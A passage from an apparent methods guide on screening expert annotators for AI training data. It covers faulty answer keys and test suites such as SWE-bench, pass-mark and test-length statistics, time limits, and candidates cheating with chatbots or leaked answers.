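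Uesato and colleagues' annotators found a wrong step in 3.4% to 19.8% of solutions with the right final answer, depending on how the researchers had trained the model and selected its answers. The rate of flawed solutions may be higher on harder problems. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examined correct answers that models had reached by shortcuts, such as guessing or searching through numbers, without a valid derivation. The researchers had experts label 300 solutions and used the labels to develop an AI detector. It found shortcuts behind 8.2% to 44.1% of the correct answers, depending on the model. The rate was 2.2% on common problems but 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions. The detector caught only about 61% of the shortcuts experts had identified, so the researchers treat these figures as lower bounds.

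Not all of these shortcuts would spoil an item. In one of the paper's examples, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, which is about 200,162, and tried primes near that value until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it skips the number theory the problem was meant to test. But a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so the match proves that the answer is right, and a candidate who preferred this solution to a wrong one would have judged well. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes more troubling solutions, which jump to the right result with no logical connection to the steps before it.

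The wording of the question can prevent some disputes. If the item asks which solution reaches the correct result, the key holds for the bread problem despite the muddled reasoning. If it asks which solution is better, someone first has to check the reasoning in the supposedly right solution, which is hard to do reliably. Two of Uesato and colleagues' annotators checked whether solutions with correct final answers contained any wrong step. They agreed 87% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and uses the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.34. Kappa was 0.915 when annotators looked for the first wrong step in solutions to problems that the model usually got wrong. The researchers suggest that a wrong answer usually comes with a fairly clear mistake, whereas faults behind a right answer can be subtle. A developer should therefore use only solutions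 that several readers all consider sound.

### Test suites that pass bad code and fail good code

The faulty longest-run program from the previous section would pass a checker that tried only "aabbbc" and the empty string. In 2023, EvalPlus showed that the tests in HumanEval and MBPP, two standard collections of short Python problems, were insufficient, and added 80 times as many. CodePrefBench takes its correctness pairs from these strengthened collections.

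Larger programs have the same problem. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real bugs and requests from open-source Python projects. A model has to change the code, and the benchmark runs tests taken from the project's original fix. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote new tests for code the old ones had never run. They also had a model write plausible but wrong fixes that passed the existing tests, then added tests to catch them. The strengthened suites rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously accepted fixes, or about 20%. In one task, the software had to convert a database password to text before passing it on. The original test used the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 fixes that left out the conversion passed.

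Another audit, in *SWE-Proof* (2026), overturned 26.8% of fixes that had passed every test. It counted a fix as wrong if a new test could distinguish it from the original fix, but two valid fixes can also behave differently. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that Yu and colleagues had this problem too. When they inspected their new tests before the main evaluation, they found that some tests in 53 of the 500 tasks depended on particular behaviour of the original fix. They revised or removed these tests, but their experience shows that a stricter suite can easily reject good code.

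The original tests had this fault too. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix didn't need, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description never mentioned. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description, so a working fix that used a different name failed.

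OpenAI chose these tasks because a strong model had trouble with them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. That is 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, later examined all 500 with two AI judges and flagged a task only if both judged that its tests would reject some reasonable correct fix. They flagged 23%. In a trial on tasks of known quality, the judges had caught 89% of the over-strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

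Aggarwal and Hu then had an AI model loosen the tests on flagged tasks and regraded 2,186 failed fixes, of which 61% passed. Some of those fixes may still be wrong, since loosening a test can also let bad code through. On tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of failed fixes passed once the researchers forced the model to loosen the tests. The difference between the two rates still suggests that the original tests had rejected a good deal of working code.

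Screening items should have fewer of these faults than SWE-bench. Programmers on software projects wrote its tests to confirm one particular fix, whereas a developer who writes a short, self-contained problem can state every requirement that the tests enforce. With little extra work, the developer can also run the passing programs from the sampled answers on thousands of random inputs and look for disagreements. If two programs disagree, either one of them is faulty and the suite needs another test, or the problem allows more than one reading and needs rewording.

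SWE-bench is still a warning against relying on one round of expert review. Three experts reviewed each task before it entered the Verified set, which was meant to remove faults like these. OpenAI initially recommended that developers switch to a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit led it to estimate that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken.

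### What a proof checker leaves unchecked

The main weakness of tests is that they can miss an input on which a claim fails. A proof checker avoids this because a valid proof rules out every such input. But the checker can only certify the formal statement it receives. A person or a model has to translate the problem from ordinary language, and the checker can't verify that the translation is faithful.

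Lean, for example, defines subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) so that it stops at zero, which makes 3 − 5 equal to 0. It will therefore accept a proof that *n* − (*n* + 1) = 0 for every natural number *n*, although the result in ordinary arithmetic is −1. If an item states this claim in English but its answer key comes from Lean, a candidate who correctly rejects the claim will lose the mark.

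A translation can also include assumptions that contradict each other, and then Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion. Someone who knows both the subject and the formal language should therefore compare the translation with the original statement and try it on a few small cases. This usually takes much less time than reading the proof, because the statement is often only a few lines long.

### What a bad key costs

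Suppose the key names the wrong answer on a share *e* of the items in a two-choice test. As with a researcher's fallible gold labels, candidates also get marks for sharing the key's errors. If a candidate judges correctly with probability *p*, the expected score is:

*p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*

If one answer in ten in the key is wrong, a strong candidate with a true accuracy of 95% scores 86% on average, and a weaker one with a true accuracy of 70% scores 66%. The gap between them shrinks by a fifth, from 25 points to 20. In general, if a fraction *e* of the key is wrong, the gap shrinks by a fraction 2*e*, so a key that is one-quarter wrong would halve it.

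The number of items needed to tell two candidates apart is proportional to the inverse square of the gap between their expected scores. Wrong answer keys narrow that gap. If a tenth of the keys are wrong, the developer needs over 50% more items to separate the same two candidates equally reliably. Even with more items from the same source, a perfect candidate's expected score would still be 90%.

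Many checker errors do less damage than a reversed key. If an incomplete test suite passes a faulty program as correct, both programs in the pair are wrong. Both are right if an overly strict suite fails a correct program. In either case, neither answer is clearly better, so the candidate will match the key about half the time. A share *t* of such items shrinks the gap by a fraction *t*, so each does half the damage of an item with a reversed key.

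However, the formula assumes that candidates judge items with bad keys as accurately as the rest. Weak candidates may do worse on them, because they will often miss the same flaws that the checks missed. If the weaker candidate agrees with the bad keys 60% of the time instead of 30%, their score rises from 66% to 69%, and the gap falls to 17 points, almost a third less than it would be with a correct key.

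### Finding and repairing bad keys

The developer can catch most bad keys by having a few trusted experts take the test first, without seeing the key. Suppose three experts judge each item, each is right 95% of the time, their errors are independent and a tenth of the keys are wrong. If only one expert disagrees with a key, the chance that the key is wrong is 0.6%. If two disagree, it is about 68%, and if all three do, it is 99.9%. The developer should therefore review every item on which at least two experts disagree with the key. Experts can misread an item in the same way, so the developer should check the item before changing the key, even when all three disagree with it.

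The developer needs only a few such experts, and researchers can fill the role themselves if the material is easy enough. Uesato and colleagues did this when they screened annotators for school-level mathematics. They used only solutions for which three of the researchers had unanimously agreed on the first major mistake, and they admitted 21 of 91 candidates.

The experts should commit to a verdict before they see the key, because people who start from somebody else's verdict can miss a lot. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, the engineers formed their own view of each task before reading the automated analysis. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Rating a lesson is more subjective than checking a program,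 so these figures may not carry over, but they are a reason not to rely on one reviewer who has already seen the answer.

Candidates' test results can expose more bad answer keys. In Aggarwal and Hu's study, the AI judges flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 leading systems had solved, compared with 5% of those that at least 90% had solved. An item that strong candidates miss is therefore suspect, though it may just be hard.

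Comparing strong and weak candidates helps to distinguish a reversed key from an item that has two equally good answers or is too hard for everyone. If the key is reversed, a candidate with a true accuracy of 95% will match it only 5% of the time, while one with 70% will match it 30% of the time, so the better candidate scores lower. In the other two cases, all the candidates will score around 50%, and the developer can drop the item without finding out which explanation is correct, because it doesn't separate strong candidates from weak ones. However, a very persuasive wrong answer can also fool most of the strong candidates, and an item like that may be among the most useful on the test. The developer should therefore have an expert check the key before deleting any item on which strong candidates do worse than chance.

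Candidates should also have a way to appeal. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) reports a test of AI judges in which the key recorded whether each answer repeated a specific planted falsehood. Human reviewers examined 25 cases in which a judge had objected to an answer marked clean in the key. The judge had found a different, genuine error in 22 cases, the key was wrong in two, and one case was unclear. A candidate who contradicts the key may likewise have noticed something its writer missed.

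Appeals from people of unknown ability will be less reliable, and reading them all could take a lot of expert time. The developer can ask for evidence that is quick to check, such as an input on which the program marked correct fails, or the line where a proof fails. If an appeal succeeds, the developer should rescore everyone who answered the item, including people already rejected.

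## Setting the number of items, the time limit and the pass mark

Luck can decide who passes a short test. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used a test with only four items to choose 21 annotators from 91 candidates. For each item, candidates had to identify the first major mistake in a solution, and they passed if they got at least three right.

During the paid work, the researchers had 20% of the training problems labeled twice, by different annotators, to compare the annotators. Four of the 21 annotators agreed with their colleagues less than 75% of the time. The researchers checked the disagreements and found that these four had usually made the mistakes, so they discarded the four annotators' labels, which made up 21% of the training data.

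### How often a weak candidate passes

Let *p* be a candidate's true accuracy, meaning the share of items they would get right on an endlessly long test. If the items are equally hard and the candidate's errors are independent, the chance of getting all four right is *p*⁴. There are four ways to get exactly three right, one for each item the candidate might miss, and each has probability *p*³(1 − *p*). The chance of passing is therefore:

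4*p*³(1 − *p*) + *p*⁴

This gives a chance of passing of 0.08, 0.31, 0.65 and 0.95 for true accuracies of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The table compares these with the chances of passing longer tests that also require 75% correct.

| True accuracy | 3 of 4 | 9 of 12 | 30 of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8% | 0.2% | below 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 7% | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 65% | 49% | 31% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 97% | above 99% |

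Even an 8% chance of admitting each weak candidate matters if most candidates are weak. DeepMind's expected number of passes would match the actual 21 if about 17% of its applicants were strong, with a true accuracy of 0.9, and the rest were weak, with a true accuracy of 0.3. About 15 strong candidates would pass, along with 6 of the 75 or so weak ones, so about 30% of those admitted would be weak. With 12 items and a pass mark of 9, that share would fall to about 1%.

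This illustration is not an estimate of the real pool, because very different pools would produce the same pass rate. If all 91 candidates had a true accuracy of 0.44, about 21 would also have passed, and the test would have picked them at random. Uesato and colleagues report that agreement rates were fairly bimodal, so annotators tended to be either clearly good or clearly poor. That fits a mixture of strong and weak people, but it describes only those who had already passed.

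Other projects have used longer tests and slightly higher marks. Annotators for *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark of AI tutors, took ten-item tests, and most had to get at least 8 right. Crowd workers screened for *MARS* (2024), a reasoning benchmark, answered at least 20 questions and had to score at least 80%. On average, about 7% were selected, although all had at least 1,000 approved tasks. OpenAI used 30 questions for PRM800K.

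Adding items does less to screen out middling candidates. Someone with a true accuracy of 0.7 still passes the 40-item test 31% of the time, because 70% is close to the 75% mark. To keep such people out, the developer also has to raise the mark.

### Choosing the length

In a standard method, the developer first chooses two levels of accuracy, one clearly too low and one clearly good enough, and accepts either a pass or a fail for anyone in between. The developer then sets a limit on how often the test may pass someone at the low level or fail someone at the high level, and adds items until some pass mark keeps both rates within that limit.

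de Gruijter (1985), in *Test Length and Accuracy of Pass/Fail Decisions in CRM*, did this for accuracies of 0.65 and 0.85. (CRM is criterion-referenced measurement, or testing against a fixed standard.) On ten items with a mark of 8, the weaker candidate passes 26% of the time and the stronger one fails 18% of the time. Twenty items with a mark of 16 reduce these rates to 12% and 17%.

Adding items can also make a test slightly worse, because the pass mark has to be a whole number. With 15 items and a pass mark of 12, neither error rate exceeds 18%, but the weaker candidate passes 23% of the time with 17 items and a pass mark of 13, the best mark for that length by de Gruijter's method. A developer should try several lengths in a spreadsheet before choosing one.

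### Allowing for guesses and slips

Guessing was a minor problem in the DeepMind test. The solutions that annotators later labelled had about six steps on average, so someone who picked a step at random in each of four such solutions would have about a 2% chance of passing. With only two choices per item, the chance would be 31%.

Guessing also narrows the gap between people who know something and people who know a lot. Suppose the weak and strong candidates from the illustration take a test in which they pick the better answer from each pair. They recognise it in 30% and 90% of the pairs respectively and guess at random on the rest, so they score 65% and 95% on average, and the gap between them halves from 60 points to 30.

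To keep both error rates below 5%, the developer would need 7 find-the-mistake items and a pass mark of 5. With pairs, the developer would need 16 items and a pass mark of 14. At two and a half minutes per item, the first test takes about 18 minutes and the second takes 40.

A test can need far more items when the developer doesn't know how often people guess or slip, meaning they miss an item they know. Wilcox (1980), in *An Approach to Measuring the Achievement or Proficiency of an Examinee*, wanted to separate people who knew at most 70% of the material from those who knew at least 90%, with a pass mark of 80% and 90% confidence in each decision. He needed about 29 items if nobody guessed or slipped, 39 if people might slip on up to 2% of the items they knew, and 87 if they might slip on up to 5%.

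For multiple-choice items, Wilcox assumed that people might get up to 10% of the items they knew wrong and guess 15% to 30% of the others correctly. The test then needed 2,621 items because, in the worst case, someone who knows 70% of the material scores 79%, which is hard to distinguish from the 80% pass mark. This is less of a problem with pairs, because the chance of a lucky guess is known to be about one half and the developer can raise the pass mark to allow for it.

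### Matching difficulty to the standard

The calculations so far treat all items as equally hard. Item response theory, a statistical framework widely used in test design, drops this assumption and places people and items on the same scale. The probability that someone with ability *θ* answers an item correctly is:

*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *b* is the item's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the item separates people just above that level from people just below it, and *c* is the chance that someone with very little ability gets the item right, which is about 0.5 for pairs.

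Suppose two candidates have abilities of −1 and 1, and an item has *a* = 1.5 and no guessing. If the item's difficulty is 0, they answer correctly 18% and 82% of the time. If it is −3, they do so 95% and almost 100% of the time, and if it is 3, both nearly always fail. An item is therefore most useful when its difficulty is close to the ability the developer wants to use as the cutoff. With pairs, slightly easier items work best, because lucky guesses make up more of the correct answers on hard ones.

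Estimating all three numbers for every item usually takes responses from hundreds of people, and few expert projects have that many. A small project can try its items on some trusted experts and some people clearly below the standard, such as students, and keep the items on which the two groups differ most.

If candidates get different items, each test should contain the same mix of easy and hard ones so that nobody fails because they drew harder items. Fixing the mix lowers the error rates only slightly. In de Gruijter's example with three levels of difficulty, it reduced them from 31% and 27% to 30% and 26% on a nine-item test.

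### Putting a cost on each error

A higher mark keeps out more weak candidates but also rejects more strong ones. To decide where to stop, the developer needs a cost for each error. Let *A* be the cost of admitting a weak candidate, *R* the cost of rejecting a strong one and *s* the share of candidates who are strong. The expected cost per candidate is:

*A*(1 − *s*) × P(weak candidate passes) + *Rs* × P(strong candidate fails)

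In the illustration with 17% strong candidates, the best pass mark on the 12-item test is 9 if rejecting a strong candidate is as bad as admitting a weak one. It falls to 8 if rejecting a strong candidate is more than about 1.8 times as bad, and rises to 10 only if admitting a weak one is about 12 times as bad. A rough estimate of how bad each error is compared with the other is therefore enough here.

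Suppose each test costs the developer $100. If one candidate in six is strong, replacing a strong candidate who was wrongly rejected takes about six more tests, or $600. A weak annotator who is paid $100 an hour and works 20 hours before an audit catches them costs $2,000, plus any harm from the bad labels. On these figures, admitting the weak candidate costs a little over three times as much, so the pass mark stays at 9.

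The choice is harder when many people are close to the standard. Mellenbergh, Koppelaar and van der Linden (1977), in *Dichotomous decisions based on dichotomously scored items*, analysed a 19-item statistics test taken by 184 psychology students. The teachers wanted to pass students who could answer at least 80% of all the questions that might be asked, and had set the pass mark at 15. The researchers estimated that 16% of the students passed without reaching the standard, while 7% failed despite reaching it.

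A pass mark of 15 was best if wrongly passing a student was as bad as wrongly failing one. The best mark was 17 if wrongly passing a student was three times as bad, and 14 if wrongly failing one was three times as bad. Raising the mark to 17 would have cut wrongful passes to 4% of students but raised wrongful failures to 27%, more than two-fifths of those who had reached the standard.

Mellenbergh and colleagues also point out a fairness problem. If nearly all candidates are weak, the pass mark with the lowest expected loss is very high, so a strong candidate may fail because of who else applied. One way to limit this is to decide the largest share of strong candidates the test may reject, say 5%, and never set the mark so high that it rejects more.

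### Candidates who do worse on the test than on the job

All these calculations assume that people perform as well on the test as they would at work, but they may do worse, for example because someone is watching them. *Does Stress Impact Technical Interview Performance?* (2020) reports a randomised trial that also appears in Mahnaz Behroozi's dissertation, *Toward Fixing Bad Practices in Software Engineering Hiring Process*. In the trial, 48 computer science students had 30 minutes to solve a common interview problem on a whiteboard, which was to find the longest stretch of a string in which no character repeats. One group worked alone in a closed room, while the other worked in front of an experimenter and had to think aloud.

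In the watched group, 62% failed to produce a correct program, compared with 36% of those who worked alone. The median watched participant passed one of the three test cases, while the median participant working alone passed all three. Watched participants also reported more frustration and stress. None of the five women who finished in the watched group solved the problem, while all four who worked alone did, but these groups are too small to support a conclusion about women in general.

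The trial changed two things at once, so some of the harm may have come from having to talk while thinking. Students wearing eye-tracking glasses in a mock interview may also react differently from professionals applying for work. The difference in scores was statistically significant, but its size is uncertain with only 48 people.

In a later experiment by Behroozi, Parnin and Brown (2022), both groups thought aloud. One group worked alone and recorded their screens, and the other stood at a whiteboard in front of an experimenter. According to *How do Software Engineering Candidates Prepare for Technical Interviews?* (2025), the recorded format improved both technical performance and communication. Some of the benefit may have come from using a computer instead of a whiteboard. Still, annotators seldom solve problems in front of an audience, so a developer loses little by letting candidates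 work alone.

Candidates may also fail because they misunderstood the instructions. Partly for this reason, *POQue* (2022), a dataset about everyday events, did not use its own qualification test. It gave workers feedback instead and kept those who improved. This approach is riskier when the work requires expertise that feedback can't supply, but a few practice items with explanations would prevent many misunderstandings.

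The developer can also offer a second attempt with new items if the test is long enough. If everyone who failed the four-item test in the illustration could try once more, the share of weak candidates among those admitted would rise from 30% to 44%. With 12 items and a pass mark of 9, it would stay below 2%.

### Senior experts and unpaid tests

A senior mathematician may be very good at finding gaps in proofs in their field but slow at competition problems, which a recent student may have practised for months. *Hiring is Broken*, an analysis of posts on the website Hacker News, found similar concerns about coding interviews, which people considered irrelevant to real work, too time-consuming and biased towards younger developers. People who post complaints may not be typical, and the analysis can't show how many good candidates fail.

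Romaniuk (2026), in *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers*, argues that most interview topics matter in real projects, but that artificial conditions can still make the interview a poor test. Romaniuk proposes drawing the tasks from work the person would soon be doing, allowing the usual tools and stopping once there is enough evidence for a decision. The paper's survey of 911 people offers only weak support, because within each period they rated, every respondent gave the same answer to four separate questions about how far interviews differed from real work. This suggests that they didn't consider the questions individually.

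The proposal makes sense for annotators regardless of the survey. Items that ask candidates to judge answers like those in the job give less of an advantage to people who have recently practised puzzles. If the job does require solving problems, the developer can publish sample items and let candidates choose their specialism.

Some strong candidates never take the test, particularly if it is long and unpaid. Experts with well-paid work elsewhere give up more income by spending an hour on it, so an unpaid test may put off the people the developer most wants. For *QuALITY* (2021), a reading-comprehension dataset, researchers paid crowd workers $5 for completing a ten-question test on a 3,000-word passage, and another $5 for passing. The same arrangement could work for experts at a higher rate.

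Testing in two stages keeps the cost down. Suppose the developer gives everyone four items, rejects those who get fewer than two right and gives the rest eight more, keeping the pass mark at 9 out of 12. In the illustration, about two-thirds of the weak candidates would leave after the first four items, and candidates would take fewer than eight items on average. A strong candidate's chance of passing would fall by less than 0.2 percentage points. The developer could pay candidates only for the second stage, since the first takes about ten minutes.

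But a second stage can lose people for reasons other than ability. *Needle in a Haystack* (2022) invited 26 crowd workers who had passed a first test to complete ten more tasks, to test whether they could keep up the work. Only 12 passed. Some of the others may have found the tasks too hard, while others may have chosen to spend their time on something else.

### Strict or generous time limits

A strict limit gives all candidates the same amount of time, so people with free evenings can't gain an advantage by spending five hours on a one-hour test. It also keeps the test's cost predictable and makes cheating a little harder. If the job has deadlines, a candidate who needs an hour to compare two short programs may be too slow, however accurate they are. Behroozi similarly argues that in interviews, stress from time pressure is different from the stress of being watched, and that an employer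 may have good reason to test how people handle time pressure.

The main objection to a strict time limit is that it rewards speed, which may have little to do with good judgment. In Inglis and Alcock's study, mathematicians spent about as long on each proof as students, who were far less accurate, so speed would not have distinguished the two groups.

Time limits may also make candidates more anxious. In *Using a virtual reality interview simulator to explore factors influencing people's behavior* (2023), timing the answers was one of five factors that affected interviewees' anxiety, experience and performance, although the type of question mattered most. These were spoken interviews, so the effect may be larger or smaller when candidates read proofs or code. The whiteboard trial doesn't show whether time limits raise anxiety, because both groups had the same 30 minutes and only three people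 ran out of time.

A time limit that is even slightly too short can fail many strong candidates. A candidate with a true accuracy of 0.9 has a 97% chance of reaching a pass mark of 9 out of 12. If they run out of time after ten items and get no credit for the last two, that chance falls to 74%. On two-choice items, candidates who guess the last answers have an advantage over those who leave them blank, so the instructions should tell everyone to guess.

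A generous time limit is better for most annotation jobs, because a wrong label usually does more harm than a few extra minutes of work. The developer can time some trusted experts and allow about twice as long as they typically need. If the items are in random order, the developer can also check whether the limit is too tight by seeing whether candidates do worse on an item when it comes near the end of the test than when it comes near the beginning. Tiredness could cause the same drop, in which case the test needs fewer items or a break.

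## Keeping candidates from passing with AI or other people's answers

The calculations so far assume that candidates answer the questions themselves. In an unsupervised test taken at home, some may ask an AI model instead, and even a few weak candidates who do so can make up a sizeable share of those who pass. Suppose 100 people, 17 of them strong, take 12 find-the-mistake items with a pass mark of 9. If everyone works alone, 16 or 17 strong candidates pass and hardly any weak ones do. If one weak candidate in twenty uses a model that gets nearly everything right, about a fifth of those who pass are weak. If one in four does, more than half are. Adding items or raising the pass mark doesn't help, because the model does just as well on the harder test, while more of the honest candidates fail.

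### Why AI does well on checkable problems

AI developers train their models on the same kind of checkable problems that researchers use to screen experts. The model attempts each problem many times, a checker marks each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Nobody has to label anything, so a developer can repeat this across a huge number of problems and train a model to score as well as an expert.

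AI can now solve even very hard math problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised version of Tier 4, the research-level problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath set, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). By then, AI had solved every problem in the tier at least once. Candidates don't need special access to a model this strong, since OpenAI said in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that paying ChatGPT users would get it within days.

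AI still fails to solve some checkable problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem and Lean as the checker. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. But no mathematician had solved any of these problems as of August 2026. An entry test needs problems that a good candidate can finish in minutes, and current models can solve nearly all of those.

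Test items that ask candidates to judge existing work offer little extra protection against AI use. A model can choose between two answers by solving the problem itself and comparing results, or between two programs by running them. Finding the first wrong step in a long proof was still hard for GPT-5 in 2025, but candidates now have much stronger models.

### Screening questions for programmers

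Researchers who study programmers faced a simpler version of this problem before chatbots existed. They often pay strangers online to answer surveys about software, and some of them can't program. In one survey, a recruitment service supplied 129 people who said they could. When the researchers showed them a short program that printed "hello world" backwards and asked for its output, only 33 answered correctly.

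In *Do you really code?* (2021), Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues looked for questions that programmers could answer quickly and other people could not. They wrote 16 multiple-choice questions, such as what a compiler does or what a few lines of code return, and tried them on 50 known programmers and 100 people recruited as non-programmers. They then gave the questions to 52 workers on the crowdsourcing site Clickworker who had listed programming as a skill, and 42% of these workers scored lower than every known programmer. Some of them may have listed the skill honestly, since people who write web pages or use Excel may consider that programming.

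The researchers also tested whether people could cheat. They gave eight of the questions to 47 Clickworkers who had not listed programming as a skill, let them use any source, and paid them €2 for each correct answer. On the definition of a recursive function, 76% were right, compared with 30% of the earlier non-programmers. Guessing explains part of the increase, because the researchers had removed the "I don't know" option. On two questions about a piece of code, about a quarter were right, not much better than guessing.

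A time limit helped with questions that people could look up. With 30 seconds for the recursion question, the number of cheats who passed would have fallen from 36 to 8, but the limit would also have failed 4 of the 50 programmers. So in 2021, a researcher could rely on web searches being slow and not much help with unfamiliar code.

ChatGPT can answer questions meant to screen out non-programmers, and a time limit may not prevent people from using it. In *ChatGPT-Resistant Screening Instrument for Identifying Non-Programmers*, Serafini, Otto and colleagues (2024) gave it six such questions that an earlier study had recommended using with time limits. It answered all six correctly without seeing the answer options. The researchers then estimated how long someone would need to cheat this way. For the recursion question, they allowed 17 seconds for typing, 4 for the reply and 5 for choosing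 an answer, a total of 26 seconds when the limit was 30.

Researchers designed 28 new questions to be hard to pass on to ChatGPT. Most showed a picture of a programming concept for 7 to 15 seconds, then a short question with 12 to 15 seconds to answer. Others used code with irrelevant lines added, or calculations that ChatGPT tended to get wrong. The researchers tried the questions on 51 programmers and 70 non-programmers, and asked about half of each group to use ChatGPT.

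Six of the picture questions worked best. Programmers working without ChatGPT answered each one correctly at least 92% of the time, while non-programmers told to use ChatGPT did so 18% to 33% of the time. The researchers calculated that requiring five correct answers out of six would admit 94.83% of programmers and exclude 99.47% of non-programmers.

That second figure is probably too high, because it comes from averaging the success rates and treating a person's answers as independent, when people differed a lot. Six of the 33 non-programmers using ChatGPT got more than half of the 28 questions right, possibly because they could program after all. The experiment was also a weak test of ChatGPT, since 61% of these non-programmers used it on five questions or fewer. Many said they didn't have time to enter the question.

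By the time Serafini and colleagues published, ChatGPT could read images, but they expected the short time limits to keep protecting the picture questions. Two years later, members of the same group reported that ChatGPT could get round these questions (Naiakshina, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026, *Robust Methods for Developer Screening in Rapidly Evolving AI Contexts*). They tested video and audio questions on 74 people and recommended six audio questions, which revealed the key information gradually. Non-programmers using ChatGPT struggled to answer these in time.

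The audio questions may also stop working. They work because a person needs several seconds to pass a question on to the AI, but OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra can operate a computer and fill in online forms itself. An experiment in which people operate ChatGPT by hand can't measure how well the questions stop a model that doesn't need a person to operate it.

In *Weak Programmers Need Not Apply, LLMs Welcome!*, Ryan, Roedig and Stol (2026) examined whom the older questions exclude, using an unpaid survey with 1,048 eligible respondents that had closed ten months before ChatGPT appeared. Two of Danilova and colleagues' questions and two attention checks had excluded 86 people. Three researchers read everything those people had written and judged, by majority, that 74 were probably genuine programmers. One question may have contributed to these exclusions because, in languages that number characters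 from zero, as most do, its program starts reading one place past the end of the text. A careful programmer might therefore have expected an error.

Ryan and colleagues then gave the six questions recommended in 2021 to five free chatbots. All five answered five of the questions correctly, and three also answered the sixth, which asked for the output of a program that reverses some text. The other two gave answers close enough to the correct output for someone to pick the right option from a list. All five chatbots gave the wrong output for another short program used in screening, but a free website that runs code gave the correct output.

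Researchers still use these questions. *What Motivates Whom?* (2026) took its screening questions from the 2021 set and required every answer to be correct. *Reading Between the Code Lines* (2026) showed its code as images, partly because free chatbots limit how many images a user can submit. These measures may still stop people who would cheat only if it took no effort.

Time limits are even less useful for hiring experts. Questions with a 12-second limit can identify people who have never programmed, but they can't show who will notice a missing case in a proof. A question that asks candidates to judge an answer needs a limit of several minutes, which leaves plenty of time to ask an AI.

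### AI use in paid work

Candidates who pass honestly may still use AI once they have the job. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, a report for the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors who worked on improving OpenAI's models through outside companies. Two said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said it happened all the time and that, in a group of thousands, "tons" had been caught. Another admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter that mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

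Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI projects. Mercor told 404 Media that its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used them. A few anonymous accounts aren't enough to establish how common this is, and the people caught may be only the careless ones.

Cox also obtained an internal document for contractors who review other contractors' work. It told reviewers not to use AI detectors because "They are not reliable," and not to use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. Instead, they were to look at the overall pattern of a contractor's work, and not tell the contractor what had raised suspicion. According to the contractors, signs of AI use include repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI and very fast completion.

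The advice about detectors seems sound, because Ryan and colleagues found that ChatGPT judged a piece of AI-written text to be probably human after one simple rewrite. Some researchers still use chatbots as a first filter. For *Engagement in Code Review*, Alami et al. (2025) recruited software engineers to interview and had ChatGPT check their screening answers for AI-written text before reading the answers themselves. Of 500 people, 353 qualified, but that figure doesn't show how many AI-written answers got through.

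Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, and 44% said they had seen signs of AI use in written answers they had collected from crowd workers. Nearly all of those had expected it, but half didn't know what precautions to take. Researchers most often spotted it from writing style and unusually fast completion.

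Reviewers can't use writing style to detect AI use in preference comparisons, because an annotator who copies an AI's verdict produces the same click as one who worked through the problem. Asking for a written justification gives reviewers some text to examine, but AI can write that too.

Comparing annotators with one another may not expose AI use either. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared labels from language models, trained human coders and 165 crowd workers on text-labelling tasks from published research. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to discourage the crowd workers from using AI. The models agreed with the trained coders about as much as the coders agreed with each other, while the crowd workers agreed with the coders less. On tasks like these, a crowd worker who secretly used a model for every label would probably have looked more reliable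 than one who did the work unaided.

Passing the entry test also doesn't show whether someone will try. A fourth contractor told Cox that they sometimes chose answers at random or picked the worst one to sabotage the training. Hidden items may catch people who do this, unless they recognise the items.

### Shared answers and borrowed accounts

Candidates can also get answers from each other. Danilova and colleagues designed their questions with this in mind, because Clickworkers use forums to exchange information about studies. Ryan and colleagues describe "survey farms", groups that complete paid surveys in bulk and can share correct answers. They cite a health survey that received 73 responses in about seven months. After the researchers added a $5 gift card, another 2,440 arrived within three days, and the researchers discarded all of them. Expert annotation pays far more than $5, so the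 incentive to cheat is greater, although a difficult test deters people who would click through a survey.

A test can still work when a small share of its answers has leaked. Suppose a weak candidate with a true accuracy of 0.3 already knows the answers to some items in a large pool. The test draws 12 items at random from that pool, and the pass mark is again 9.

| Share of the pool that has leaked | Weak candidate's chance of passing |
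|---|---|
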